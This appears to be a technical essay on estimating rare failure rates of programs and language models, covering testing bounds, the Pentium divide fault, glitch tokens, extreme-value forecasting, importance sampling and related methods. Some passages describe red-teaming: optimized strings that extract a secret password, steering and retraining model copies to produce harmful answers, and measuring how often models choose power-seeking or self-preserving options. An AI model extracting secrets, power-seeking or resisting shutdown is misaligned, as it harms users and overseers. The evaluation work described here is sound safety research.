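Nobody has a comparable way to count the defects in a neural network's weights, and the bound can't be calculated without that count, N. N may not be small, either. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case of a program with infinitely many defects, each infinitely small, in which testing and repair never improve the failure rate. A language model may be somewhere between that case and ordinary code.

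### When repairs go wrong

The derivation assumes that testers notice each failure and repair its cause at once, that the repair adds no new defect and leaves the others unchanged, and that the conditions of use stay the same. The assumption about repairs is the most doubtful. Attempted repairs often introduce new defects, as Littlewood (1996) points out in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, and even after a good repair nobody knows how much the program has improved.

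Two accounts of Adams's data differ on how often repairs go wrong, but both contradict the assumption that every repair succeeds. Cobb and Mills write that he traced most failures to an earlier attempt to fix something else. Others derive from his work a correction factor of 0.85, so 100 repairs remove only about 85 defects overall. Both claims could be true, since the first is about failures and the second is about defects, and a few bad repairs could cause many failures.

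Bishop and Bloomfield worked out how imperfect diagnosis and repair change the bound. If a defect has to cause d failures before anyone diagnoses it correctly, the bound becomes d times as large. If a repair adds a defect, that defect has been through only the tests run since the repair, so its share of the bound is larger than that of an old one. Suppose a repair introduces ten new defects after 900,000 of the million tests. Each can contribute up to one failure in about 270,000 uses, ten times as much as an original defect, so together they double the bound. The difference fades with enough further testing, so Bishop and Bloomfield expected the bound to hold in the long run. A system that keeps modifying itself may never reach the long run, because it keeps adding defects.

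A programmer can correct the file-splitting routine by changing a few lines, but developers who retrain a language model to stop making some mistake adjust many of its weights, which can also raise or lower the rates of its other defects.

### Ten times the testing for a tenth of the failures

Measurements on large systems, beginning with Adams's, show that a program's failure rate falls only about as fast as 1/T, where T is the amount of testing, even though each defect's chance of surviving falls exponentially with the number of tests. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) tried to explain this difference in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. They had worked out their result independently of Bishop and Bloomfield and presented it in 1996.

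They assumed that every test failure leads to a repair, so the failure rate is also the rate at which defects disappear. Because a program starts with a finite number of defects, they derived a limit of k/T on the failure rate, where k is a constant smaller than the initial number of defects. They argued that a large system's failure rate stays close to this limit over a wide range, from when the tests outnumber the initial defects until the number of tests approaches the number of possible inputs.

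The last defects rarely show up in tests because failure rates vary widely from defect to defect. Suppose 100 defects have rates spread evenly over five powers of ten, with 20 between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, another 20 between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in testing removes roughly one more group of 20 and cuts the program's failure rate to about a tenth, so halving the failure rate requires doubling all the testing done so far. In a program with only a few defects, the failure rate instead falls exponentially once tests have had time to find them.

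Replacing "at most k/T" with "about k/T" is an approximation that assumes a large system, and real programs can do somewhat better or worse over a given period of testing. With Adams's spread, increasing testing from 100 to 1,000 years cuts the failure rate only about fivefold.

Brady and colleagues also conclude that code that seldom runs can add as much to the failure rate as code that runs often. It has fewer chances to fail, but random tests also run it less often, so more of its defects survive, and the two effects cancel out. A module that runs on one task in 1,000 adds as much to the failure rate as one that runs on every task, if the two were equally faulty before testing.

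Brady and colleagues also found that a tester's measurements give little information about how a program will perform for someone else. A team that tests one part of a program soon sees few failures there, but a different tester often finds important defects quickly. They call this a version of Murphy's law. Testing removes only the fewest defects needed for the program to pass its tests, and the others can be triggered when people use it differently.

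### One division in nine billion

A famous example is the Pentium processor, which Intel sold from 1993 with a mistake in the circuit that divides numbers.

The circuit worked much like long division on paper, but in base 4. At each step it chose the next digit of the answer from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 by looking up the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor in a table built into the chip. Of the table's 2,048 cells, 1,066 were meant to hold a digit. Five cells that should have held 2 held 0. When a division reached one of them, the circuit subtracted nothing instead of twice the divisor, and the remainder became too large for the later steps to correct.

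Few divisions reached those cells. The divisor had to begin with one of five patterns of bits followed by six ones, which is true of about one number in 200, and the remainder then had to take a particular course over several steps. Intel estimated that one in nine billion divisions of random numbers was affected. The error could be large. For example, the chip gave 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374, when the answer is 1.33382.

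Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, came across the fault in June 1994 while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) on several computers. The one with a Pentium gave a different result from the rest. It took him until October to rule out his own program and the other parts of the machine as the cause. Intel had reportedly found the fault independently that summer but had not announced it. In December it offered to replace the chips and set aside $475 million for the cost.

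By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in nine billion with 95% confidence takes 27 billion random divisions without an error. A Pentium could have done these in about five hours, since it ran at 60 million cycles a second and needed at most 39 cycles for a division. The hard parts were getting correct answers to compare against, which Nicely got from his other computers, and running the test before the chip was made, when engineers had only a far slower simulation of it. Someone who knew about the lookup table could have checked it with 2,048 comparisons.

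IBM, which sold computers with the chip, publicly disagreed with Intel about how much the fault mattered. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter it once every 27,000 years, and IBM estimated once every 24 days. The estimates differed because IBM assumed that people do many more divisions a day, and that the numbers in spreadsheets reach the five faulty cells far more often than random numbers do.

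### Rare inputs and deployed language models

Language models have tables with neglected entries too. A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it learns a list of numbers for each one. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-3 has 50,257 tokens. In early 2023 the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins discovered that dozens of these tokens made the model behave erratically. When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

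SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit username. The likely explanation is that the name appeared many times in the text developers used to build the model's vocabulary but hardly at all in the text they used to train the model, so training barely adjusted the numbers for that entry. Ordinary users almost never type the name, so a test that imitates ordinary use would almost never include it.

As with the Pentium, a tester who knows the structure can easily find this defect, by asking the model to repeat each of the 50,257 entries in turn. That test only covers defects that a single token triggers. There are about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens and 127 trillion triples, and real prompts run to thousands of tokens. Prompts also vary enormously in how likely they are to draw a harmful answer, and testers can use that variation to estimate failure rates too low to observe directly.

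Some defects in deployed models depend on things outside the prompt. In September 2025, Anthropic described three faults outside the models' weights that had made its Claude models worse for some users during August and early September.

One fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally made the models insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

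The third came from the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. This defect could make the system discard the most probable next word, but only with certain configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, which the company attributed partly to Claude often recovering well from isolated mistakes. The average score would also have moved very little. If the misrouting cut a model's success rate from 80% to 60% on the 0.8% of tasks it affected, the overall score would fall by 0.16 percentage points. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 points either way, and detecting the drop would take about 250,000 tasks.

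Running more tasks would not have exposed the misrouting fault if the evaluation ran on correctly configured servers, because the fault never occurred there. The compiler fault was even harder to reproduce because its behaviour changed with unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

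## Can a failure rate be estimated when no test fails?

Two assistants that each complete 3,000 test tasks without a failure have the same upper bound on their failure rate, about one in 1,000, even if one fails a hundred times as often as the other. Failure counts can't distinguish them until at least one fails.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one. A tester who has those probabilities can calculate how likely a bad answer was, even if the model gave a good one.

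In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center studied how to estimate how often a model would rank a chosen token first as its next output when given random prompts. They tried two approaches. One searched for prompts that produce the token, then corrected the estimate for the bias the search introduced. The other recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and used it to estimate how often more extreme activity would produce the token. Researchers have since developed both approaches and moved from single tokens to harmful answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) takes up the original problem for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which are too low to measure by running random prompts.

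### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the probability that the model's answer to it shows a particular bad behaviour. If a developer sent the same prompt a million times and 20 of the answers contained dangerous instructions, the prompt's elicitation probability would be about one in 50,000. The failure rate for a behaviour is the average elicitation probability of the prompts the model receives in deployment.

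*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows how to use a small set of prompts to predict the highest probabilities of a bad behaviour among the prompts in a much larger set. In most of the experiments, the bad behaviour was a specific sentence, such as one that names the ingredients of a poisonous gas. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn, so it can be calculated in one pass through the model, without the model having to write the sentence.

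Most prompts have elicitation probabilities very close to zero. To spread them out, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the upper tails of a wide range of distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel, in which S falls exponentially as ψ rises. Its logarithm is then a straight line:

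ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Only one prompt in n exceeds the score at which S equals 1/n. At that score −ln n = aψ + b, so

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting the score back into a probability shows that −ln pₙ is proportional to n^(1/a). Since a is negative, −ln pₙ shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose developers test 1,000 prompts and the model never misbehaves. They calculate that the most dangerous prompt has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and the tenth most dangerous has one in a million (10⁻⁶). One prompt in 100 therefore reaches 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴, so making prompts ten times rarer divides the exponent by 1.5. If the line continues, each further tenfold step divides it by 1.5 again.

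| How rare the prompt is | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 15 | forecast |

If this line holds, the model would misbehave about 1.3 times in a million uses. About 90% of those failures would come from prompts more dangerous than any in a typical test of 1,000 prompts. Ruling out a rate that high by testing alone would take about 2.3 million runs without a failure.

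The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the most dangerous of the 1,000 prompts had an elicitation probability of one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the one-in-a-million prompt would fall from one in 15 to one in 72. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still list it as a limitation.

### How accurate the forecasts were

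Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts, forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared it with the actual figure. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

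On average, the forecast differed from the true value by 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. Even if every forecast in the accurate 72% was off by the full factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average of about 3.5 powers of ten, or 3,000-fold. The absolute differences were below 0.02 because the probabilities were very small, but a developer who wants to know whether a failure will occur once in a million uses or once in a billion needs a forecast with a small relative error.

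The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

A fixed sentence misses every other wording of the same instructions, so in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues drew 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they varied the standing instructions that developers give a model and measured how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average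 error rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the test set had made the bad option the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

### When the test set misses a kind of failure

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain where these errors come from in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, and point out that even a perfect forecast is not an upper bound. The forecast is the level that one prompt in n exceeds on average. The chance that none of n prompts exceeds it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, so the worst prompt will be above it about 63% of the time. Jones and colleagues found underestimates only 34% of the time, so their forecasts must have tended to be too high.

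Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the forecast is usually too high. They split its error into separate terms, and the one that comes from fitting a line to a handful of top scores is positive on average for nearly every test size a developer would choose. This is partly because least squares flattens a line drawn through scattered points, and a flatter line predicts higher scores further out. A tail that falls off faster than the straight line assumes raises the forecast further, while one that falls off more slowly partly cancels the fitting error.

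The dangerous error occurs when a rare kind of prompt is much worse than the rest and the test set contains none of it. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a program had to cross a small grid, and about 1.5 in every 1,000 grids were full of traps. A test set of about 100 grids would miss the trapped kind 86% of the time, while a deployment of 2,000 grids would include at least one about 95% of the time. When the test set misses the trapped kind, the top ten scores all come from ordinary grids, and the line fitted to them carries no information about the trapped ones.

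They also gave a language model a secret password and told it never to reveal it. Most of the prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, and a few ended in strings of characters that a computer had optimized to extract it. For one password, the line predicted that the worst of about 2,000 prompts would have a 35% chance of succeeding, but the true figure was 93%.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this problem by training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. When they first tried this, the model often became more predictable by getting worse on many prompts, so they blocked any change that would raise a prompt's risk. After that, the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt fell about 60-fold, and the model became far less likely to leak the password. They checked the result on new passwords, but the test used optimized strings, a kind of attack that the training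 had included. A kind of attack that nobody has thought of would be missing from both the training and the test set.

### Making failures common on purpose

The second approach is *importance sampling*, which means drawing test cases from a distribution where failures are common and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of a case x in service, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it is not. The failure rate is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all cases. Now choose another distribution, q, and multiply and divide each term by q(x):

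Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is the average value of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) when cases come from q. A tester can therefore draw cases from q and weight each failure by p(x)/q(x). The resulting estimate is correct on average for any q that gives some probability to every case that can fail.

The coding assistant's file-cutting defect spoils one in 1,000 of the files with a thousand lines or more. A tester who draws only these long files will see about five failures in 5,000 tests. Long files are 50 times as common in this test as in service, so each failure counts as 1/50, and the estimated failure rate in service is 5/5,000 × 1/50, or one in 50,000. A tester who drew ordinary tasks would need about 250,000 of them to see five failures.

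Suppose the assistant also has a defect that ruins one short file in 10,000. The true failure rate is then about six in 50,000, but a tester who draws only long files will still report one in 50,000, and nothing in the results will look wrong. Including a few short files makes the estimate correct on average but hardly helps in a single test. If 1% of the 5,000 files are short, the test will miss this defect 199 times out of 200. When the test does catch it, the one failure on a short file counts as 98 failures, and the estimate is more than 150 times too high.

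### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much the randomness in a language model's answers matters. They gave 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to five models trained by their developers to refuse them. The requests used none of the tricks that people use to get round a model's safety training. They first had each model always choose its most probable token, which gives one fixed answer, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each request. Another model judged the answers.

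| Model | Requests that drew a harmful answer, single answer | Requests that drew at least one, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look about equally safe when they answer each of 313 requests once, with five harmful answers from Llama and three from Phi-4. After 10,000 answers, Llama had produced something harmful for 232 of the requests, and Phi-4 for 85.

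With so many answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to about 63% of the requests even if the model never gave one. The judge found one for only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo, so it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's harmless answers. If it makes such mistakes equally often on every model, false alarms could explain only a small part of Llama's 74%.

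Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. Their q is a copy of the model made less safe by *steering*, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity as it writes. They found the list by subtracting the model's average activity on safe examples from its average on unsafe ones. The copy writes the answers, the judge marks which are harmful, and each harmful answer is weighted by the probability that the original model would have written it, divided by the probability that the copy would.

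That ratio is the product of one factor per token, so small differences build up. If the copy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely than the original does, it makes the whole answer almost 14,000 times as likely. Angell and colleagues kept the copy close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities or letting the original take over after the first few tokens. Their estimates then matched those from ordinary sampling, and they used only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, while 500 ordinary answers would have only about a 5% chance of containing a failure.

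They also had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 in 10 million, but for the most dangerous rewording it was 28%. Jackson's warning against reasoning from one input to a similar one seems to apply to language models too. Ten thousand ordinary answers are too few to check an estimate like 1.3 in 10 million, but sampling the most dangerous rewordings directly did produce harmful answers sooner.

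Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further and trained the altered copy, adjusting its weights so that it produces the failure more often without straying too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events as rare as one in a billion, such as the appearance of particular tokens, which they chose because they could establish the true probabilities separately. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computing of ordinary sampling, even with the training included. On the smaller of the two models, which has about 120 million weights, 128 answers were enough for a rough estimate, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling would give no estimate from so few answers.

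### Comparing two versions that both look perfect

Developers of a self-modified system need to know whether a new version fails less often than the old one. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied this question for *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on a narrow set of examples. Their main example is a line of code that compares two secret tokens. An ordinary equality test can stop at the first difference, so an attacker can learn about the secret by timing the comparison. The researchers fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B to write a secure version, which takes the same time whatever the tokens are.

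In 2,000 runs, the original model and the fine-tuned model typically both make no mistakes. Each test therefore supports a failure rate below about one in 670, and the two tests can't show whether the fine-tuning helped. Reichherzer and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand runs in total to show, by counting failures, that the fine-tuned model fails less often. They note that developers also publish zero rates, and that OpenAI's safety report on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, gives a share of 0.0% for attempts to get round an automatic reviewer.

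Their method, ALE, uses the difference between the two models to make the failure common. If the original model gives a token u the probability M(u) and the fine-tuned model gives it N(u), they build a family of models in which the probability of u is proportional to

M(u) × [M(u)/N(u)]^α.

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to −1 gives the fine-tuned one. Positive values move past the original, in the direction away from the fine-tuned model. Suppose the original writes the insecure operator once in 1,000 times and the fine-tuned model once in 10,000. At α = 1 the rate is about one in 100, and at α = 2 about one in 11. As long as the failure remains uncommon, each step multiplies its rate by about ten, so the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line. A tester can measure the rate at values of α where failures are frequent enough to measure, then extrapolate along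 the line to estimate the rates for the original and fine-tuned models.

Extending the line back requires its slope, which Reichherzer and colleagues get from a single batch of runs. The failure rate at α is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over failing answers, of how fast the logarithm of each answer's probability changes with α. They compute this rate of change for each failing answer from the models' token probabilities. They choose α by measuring how far the altered model's output has moved from the original's, which needs no judge. In the main example they chose α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 runs failed.

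When 41 estimated failure rates were checked against direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. The rarest rates were about one in 100,000. All the tests used one model and short pieces of code.

Importance sampling, applied to the same runs, was sometimes badly wrong on longer pieces of code. Failing programs can take several forms, and the altered model does not always write the same forms as the real one. In one case, the true rate was about 1.2 in 10,000, but none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared among the altered model's failures. Importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, while the straight line's estimate was 31% too high. The 95% confidence interval for the importance-sampling estimate ran from about 50 to 120 times too low, so it did not reveal the error. The straight line was also badly wrong in some cases, including one estimate about eight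 times too low and another five times too high.

ALE needs only about 1,000 judged runs per comparison, so a developer could use it on every new version. But it works only if the modification changes how often the failure occurs. If an assistant retrains itself to work faster, the difference between the two versions may be unrelated to the failure its developers fear, in which case exaggerating that difference will not make the failure common.

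### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Engineers have long used another technique, *multilevel splitting*, to estimate the chance that a structure fails. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one case in ten gets past a first warning level, one in ten of those gets past a second, and so on through five levels, the probability of getting past all five is one in 100,000. The tester estimates each step separately, making new cases for each level from those that got past the previous one. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating the probability of an event that rare takes about 100,000 samples this way, compared with about 10 million with ordinary sampling.

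The technique needs a measure of how close a case is to failing, which is hard to define for a language model. Parulekar and Liu apply the technique to the model's internal activity and measure closeness by how near the target token is to ranking first.

*Weighted-ensemble sampling* applies a similar idea to unfinished answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start thousands of answers at once and pause them every few tokens. They group the unfinished answers by the model's internal activity or by a toxicity score, then copy answers in sparse groups and drop some in crowded ones. Each answer carries a share of the total probability, and copies split that share between them, so the final estimate stays correct on average. In one test, a small model wrote a toxic story about 12 times in a million. The method used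 14,336 samples per estimate. Ordinary sampling with that many samples would produce a toxic story only about one time in six. Over 40 repetitions, estimates from the best version of the method averaged 12.5 in a million. However, individual estimates varied by more than the rate itself, and the reference rate comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million.

### When the estimates can be trusted

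All these methods require a tester to specify the failure in advance. An estimate of how often a model leaks passwords, for example, does not show how often it deletes files. A failure-free run is weaker evidence about any one failure but covers every kind that the judge would recognise. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of widening the definition of failure after sampling. They estimated the rate of very toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, Angell and colleagues' method, which had concentrated on the original kind of failure, gave a rate 58% too low. Most versions of weighted-ensemble sampling, which draws everything from the unaltered model, were off by no more than about 2%.

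The methods also miss any kind of failure that their samples do not reach. Yang and colleagues state that observed failures cannot certify that the method covers unobserved ones. According to Parulekar and Liu, Wu and Hilton's search for prompts that produce a very rare token often finds none and returns an estimate of exactly zero. A developer could easily mistake that for good news. Reichherzer and colleagues suggest comparing the straight-line estimate with the importance-sampling estimate from the same runs. A large disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement proves little. In one of their cases, the two estimates were within a factor of three of each other, yet both were too low, by factors of about 8 and 24.

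Extrapolation would similarly miss failures on the strange tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary, such as SolidGoldMagikarp. If a tester asked the model to repeat thousands of ordinary words and fitted a line to the most error-prone ones, the results would not reveal that it fails on these tokens.

Most of the methods need access to the model's weights, internal activity or token probabilities. Without this access, a tester can still measure elicitation probabilities by sending each prompt many times, but 100 answers to a prompt are too few to measure a probability of one in a million. An outside tester who sees only answers, none of them failures, can only set an upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of runs.

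Ordinary code has no such probabilities to inspect. The assistant's file-splitting routine either drops the end of a given file or it doesn't, so each file's elicitation probability is 0 or 1, and a test with no failures shows only zeros. Multilevel splitting doesn't help, because a file of 2,999 lines is no closer to failing than one of 2,500. A system that rewrites its own tools as well as its weights can therefore acquire defects that none of these methods would detect in advance.

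Developers also have little evidence about how the methods perform at the rates that matter most. Checking an estimate of one in a billion requires knowing the true rate, which for a realistic failure takes billions of ordinary runs. Researchers have therefore checked the methods on more frequent failures, or on artificial ones with known probabilities. For example, Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and wrote that billions of prompts would require only slightly more extrapolation. Schwarzer and Niekum's results cast doubt on this claim, because a larger deployment is more likely to include a rare kind of prompt that the test set missed.

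Finally, the test prompts must resemble those the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. They suggest that developers keep forecasting on real traffic after release, so that they can update the line as the prompts change and see how close the model is getting to a failure.

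## Does a more capable tester need fewer tests?

To use importance sampling, a tester needs some idea of where failures are common. A very capable tester, whether a person or an AI system, might work this out by reasoning about the program. How many tests this saves depends on whether anything about the program indicates which inputs fail.

### When nothing points to the failing input

Suppose a program accepts N different inputs and fails on exactly one of them. The tester knows the right answer to every input and can choose each test after seeing the results of earlier ones, but sees only the program's inputs and outputs. Suppose also that neither the tester's prior knowledge nor the program's correct answers on other inputs make any untried input more likely than another to fail.

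Under these conditions, no tester can find the failing input in q tests with a probability above q/N. Suppose a tester first examines a perfect version of the program and tries some list of q inputs, with any random choices fixed in advance. The same tester then examines the faulty program. Until the tester reaches the failing input, every answer is the same as before, so the tester works through the same list and succeeds only if the failing input is on it. The list contains at most q of the N inputs, and each input is equally likely to be the failing one, so the probability of success is at most q/N. Any tester who never repeats a test achieves this maximum.

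The proof does not depend on how the tester draws up the list of inputs, so a brilliant tester does no better than one who tries them in numerical order. If the input is a single 64-bit number, a billion tests have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding the failing input.

A similar argument works even if the failing input isn't placed at random. For a given tester, the probabilities of finding the failure at each of the N possible positions add up to at most q, because every list covers at most q positions. The tester therefore has a probability of q/N or less of finding the failure in at least one position, and someone who knows the tester's method could hide a defect there.

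Failing inputs often come in clusters, and a tester might know what a cluster looks like without knowing where it is. Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, calculated how much it helps to know the cluster's size, shape and orientation. If the cluster covers a share θ of the input space and could be anywhere, each test hits it with probability θ, so q tests hit it with probability at most qθ. The best possible tester therefore needs about 1/(2θ) tests on average, while random testing needs 1/θ. Perfect knowledge of the shape saves at most about half of the tests. Chen and Merkel also found that some existing methods come close to this limit without using that knowledge.

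### When the tester can guess where to look

A tester usually has some evidence about which inputs will fail. The best strategy is to test inputs in order of how likely they are to fail, starting with the most likely. If exactly one of N possible inputs fails, the probability of finding it in q tests is the sum of the q highest probabilities. This sum equals q/N only when all N inputs are equally likely to fail.

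A tester who suspects that the coding assistant reads long files in blocks will try files of exactly 1,000, 1,024 and 2,000 lines, and the 1,000-line file exposes the assistant's file-cutting defect. Ruling out such a defect with random tasks alone would take about 150,000 tasks.

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how much this skill can help at most. They divide the input space into k classes, so that either every input in a class fails or none does. Their ideal tester knows the classes and tests each one once, while a random tester tests some classes repeatedly and misses others. After n random tests, the untested classes contain on average at most k/(en) of all inputs, by the same calculation as Bishop and Bloomfield's bound. Covering 90% of inputs therefore takes at most about 3.7k random tests, compared with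 about 0.9k for the ideal tester.

Random testing thus needs at most 4.1 times as many tests as the ideal tester. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, each of the ideal tester's tests must take under 41 milliseconds, including any analysis of the program. Otherwise random testing is expected to reach 90% sooner.

In general, the ratio for covering a share x of inputs is at most 1/(ex(1 − x)). This limit is 37 for 99% of inputs and about 370 for 99.9%, so skill can help much more when the remaining failures are rare. In Böhme and Paul's simulations, however, the ideal tester had to be considerably faster than these limits would require to keep its advantage. Real testers also don't know the classes.

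### Right answers from a faulty program

Some programs have enough mathematical structure that users can get the right answer for every input without finding the defect. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum introduced this technique, called self-correction, in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (1994). The lecture notes *Randomness and Computation* (Rubinfeld and Rawangwong, 2026) give a short proof for linear functions.

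A function g is linear if g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y) for all inputs x and y. An example is multiplying a whole number from 0 to 100 by 7 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 101. Suppose a program P is meant to compute this function but is wrong on up to one-eighth of the inputs, and nobody knows which. One way to compute g(x) is to pick a random y, run P on y and on x − y, and add the two results, taking remainders after dividing by 101 at each step.

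Suppose P returns 0 for the input 50, when the right answer is 47. If the random y is 83, then x − y is −33, which has the remainder 68. P returns 76 for 83 and 72 for 68. These add up to 148, whose remainder is 47.

Since y is equally likely to be any input, so is x − y. Each is one of P's bad inputs with probability at most 1/8, so the probability that at least one is bad is at most 1/4. P's results on both are therefore right, and add up to g(x), with probability at least 3/4. Repeating this with new random values of y and taking the most common answer makes an error less likely. By the bound in the notes, 215 repetitions, or 430 runs of P, reduce the probability of a wrong answer to less than one in a billion.

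This guarantee covers every input, including those on which P always fails. It doesn't contradict the q/N bound, because nobody has located the failing inputs. P's users can work out the right answer for any failing input from answers on other inputs.

Self-correction also greatly reduces the testing needed. The tester only has to show that P is right on seven-eighths of the inputs, and 23 random tests without a failure do that with 95% confidence, however many inputs there are. The tester needs to know only one right answer. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong describe a test that picks x and y at random and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). If the share of pairs that fail this check is below 2/9, then P agrees with some linear function on all but at most that share of inputs. Twenty-three successful checks again suffice for 95% confidence. The one known answer is needed because a program that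 multiplies by 8 instead of 7 would pass every check.

The limit of 2/9 matters because a function that fails the check that often can be far from linear. The notes give an example, due to Coppersmith, of a function that returns 1, 0 or −1 depending on the input's remainder after division by 3. It fails the check two times out of nine, yet the closest linear function agrees with it on only a third of inputs.

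### Why reasoning has no known equivalent

Self-correction works for a function when its value at any input can be computed quickly from its values at random inputs. Complexity theorists call such a function *random-self-reducible*. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's definition, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, lets the distribution of each random input depend on the original input's length but on nothing else about it.

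Polynomials of low degree have this property. The tester draws a random line through the input, evaluates the polynomial at several other points on the line, and uses those values to work out the value at the original point. Gemmell, Lipton and Rubinfeld extended the technique from finite number systems to the rational numbers.

Many important problems probably lack the property. The NP-complete problems include many scheduling and packing puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that these problems have no random self-reduction that chooses all its random inputs in advance, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Their proof doesn't rule out reductions that choose each input after seeing earlier answers. They also showed that some problems thought to be even harder do have such reductions, so difficulty is not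 the obstacle. The algebra that ties the answers together seems to be what matters.

Nobody knows of any such algebra for a task like "repair this program". No known operation splits the task into two random tasks whose solutions add up to the repair, and a faulty program may have many acceptable repairs. A few of the coding assistant's tasks come closer. To replace every tab in a file with spaces, the assistant can cut the file at a random line, process the two parts separately and join the results. This would almost always split a 3,000-line file into parts that don't trigger the file-cutting defect. But the parts are not random files, so a defect triggered by the text of a particular line would still cause a failure.

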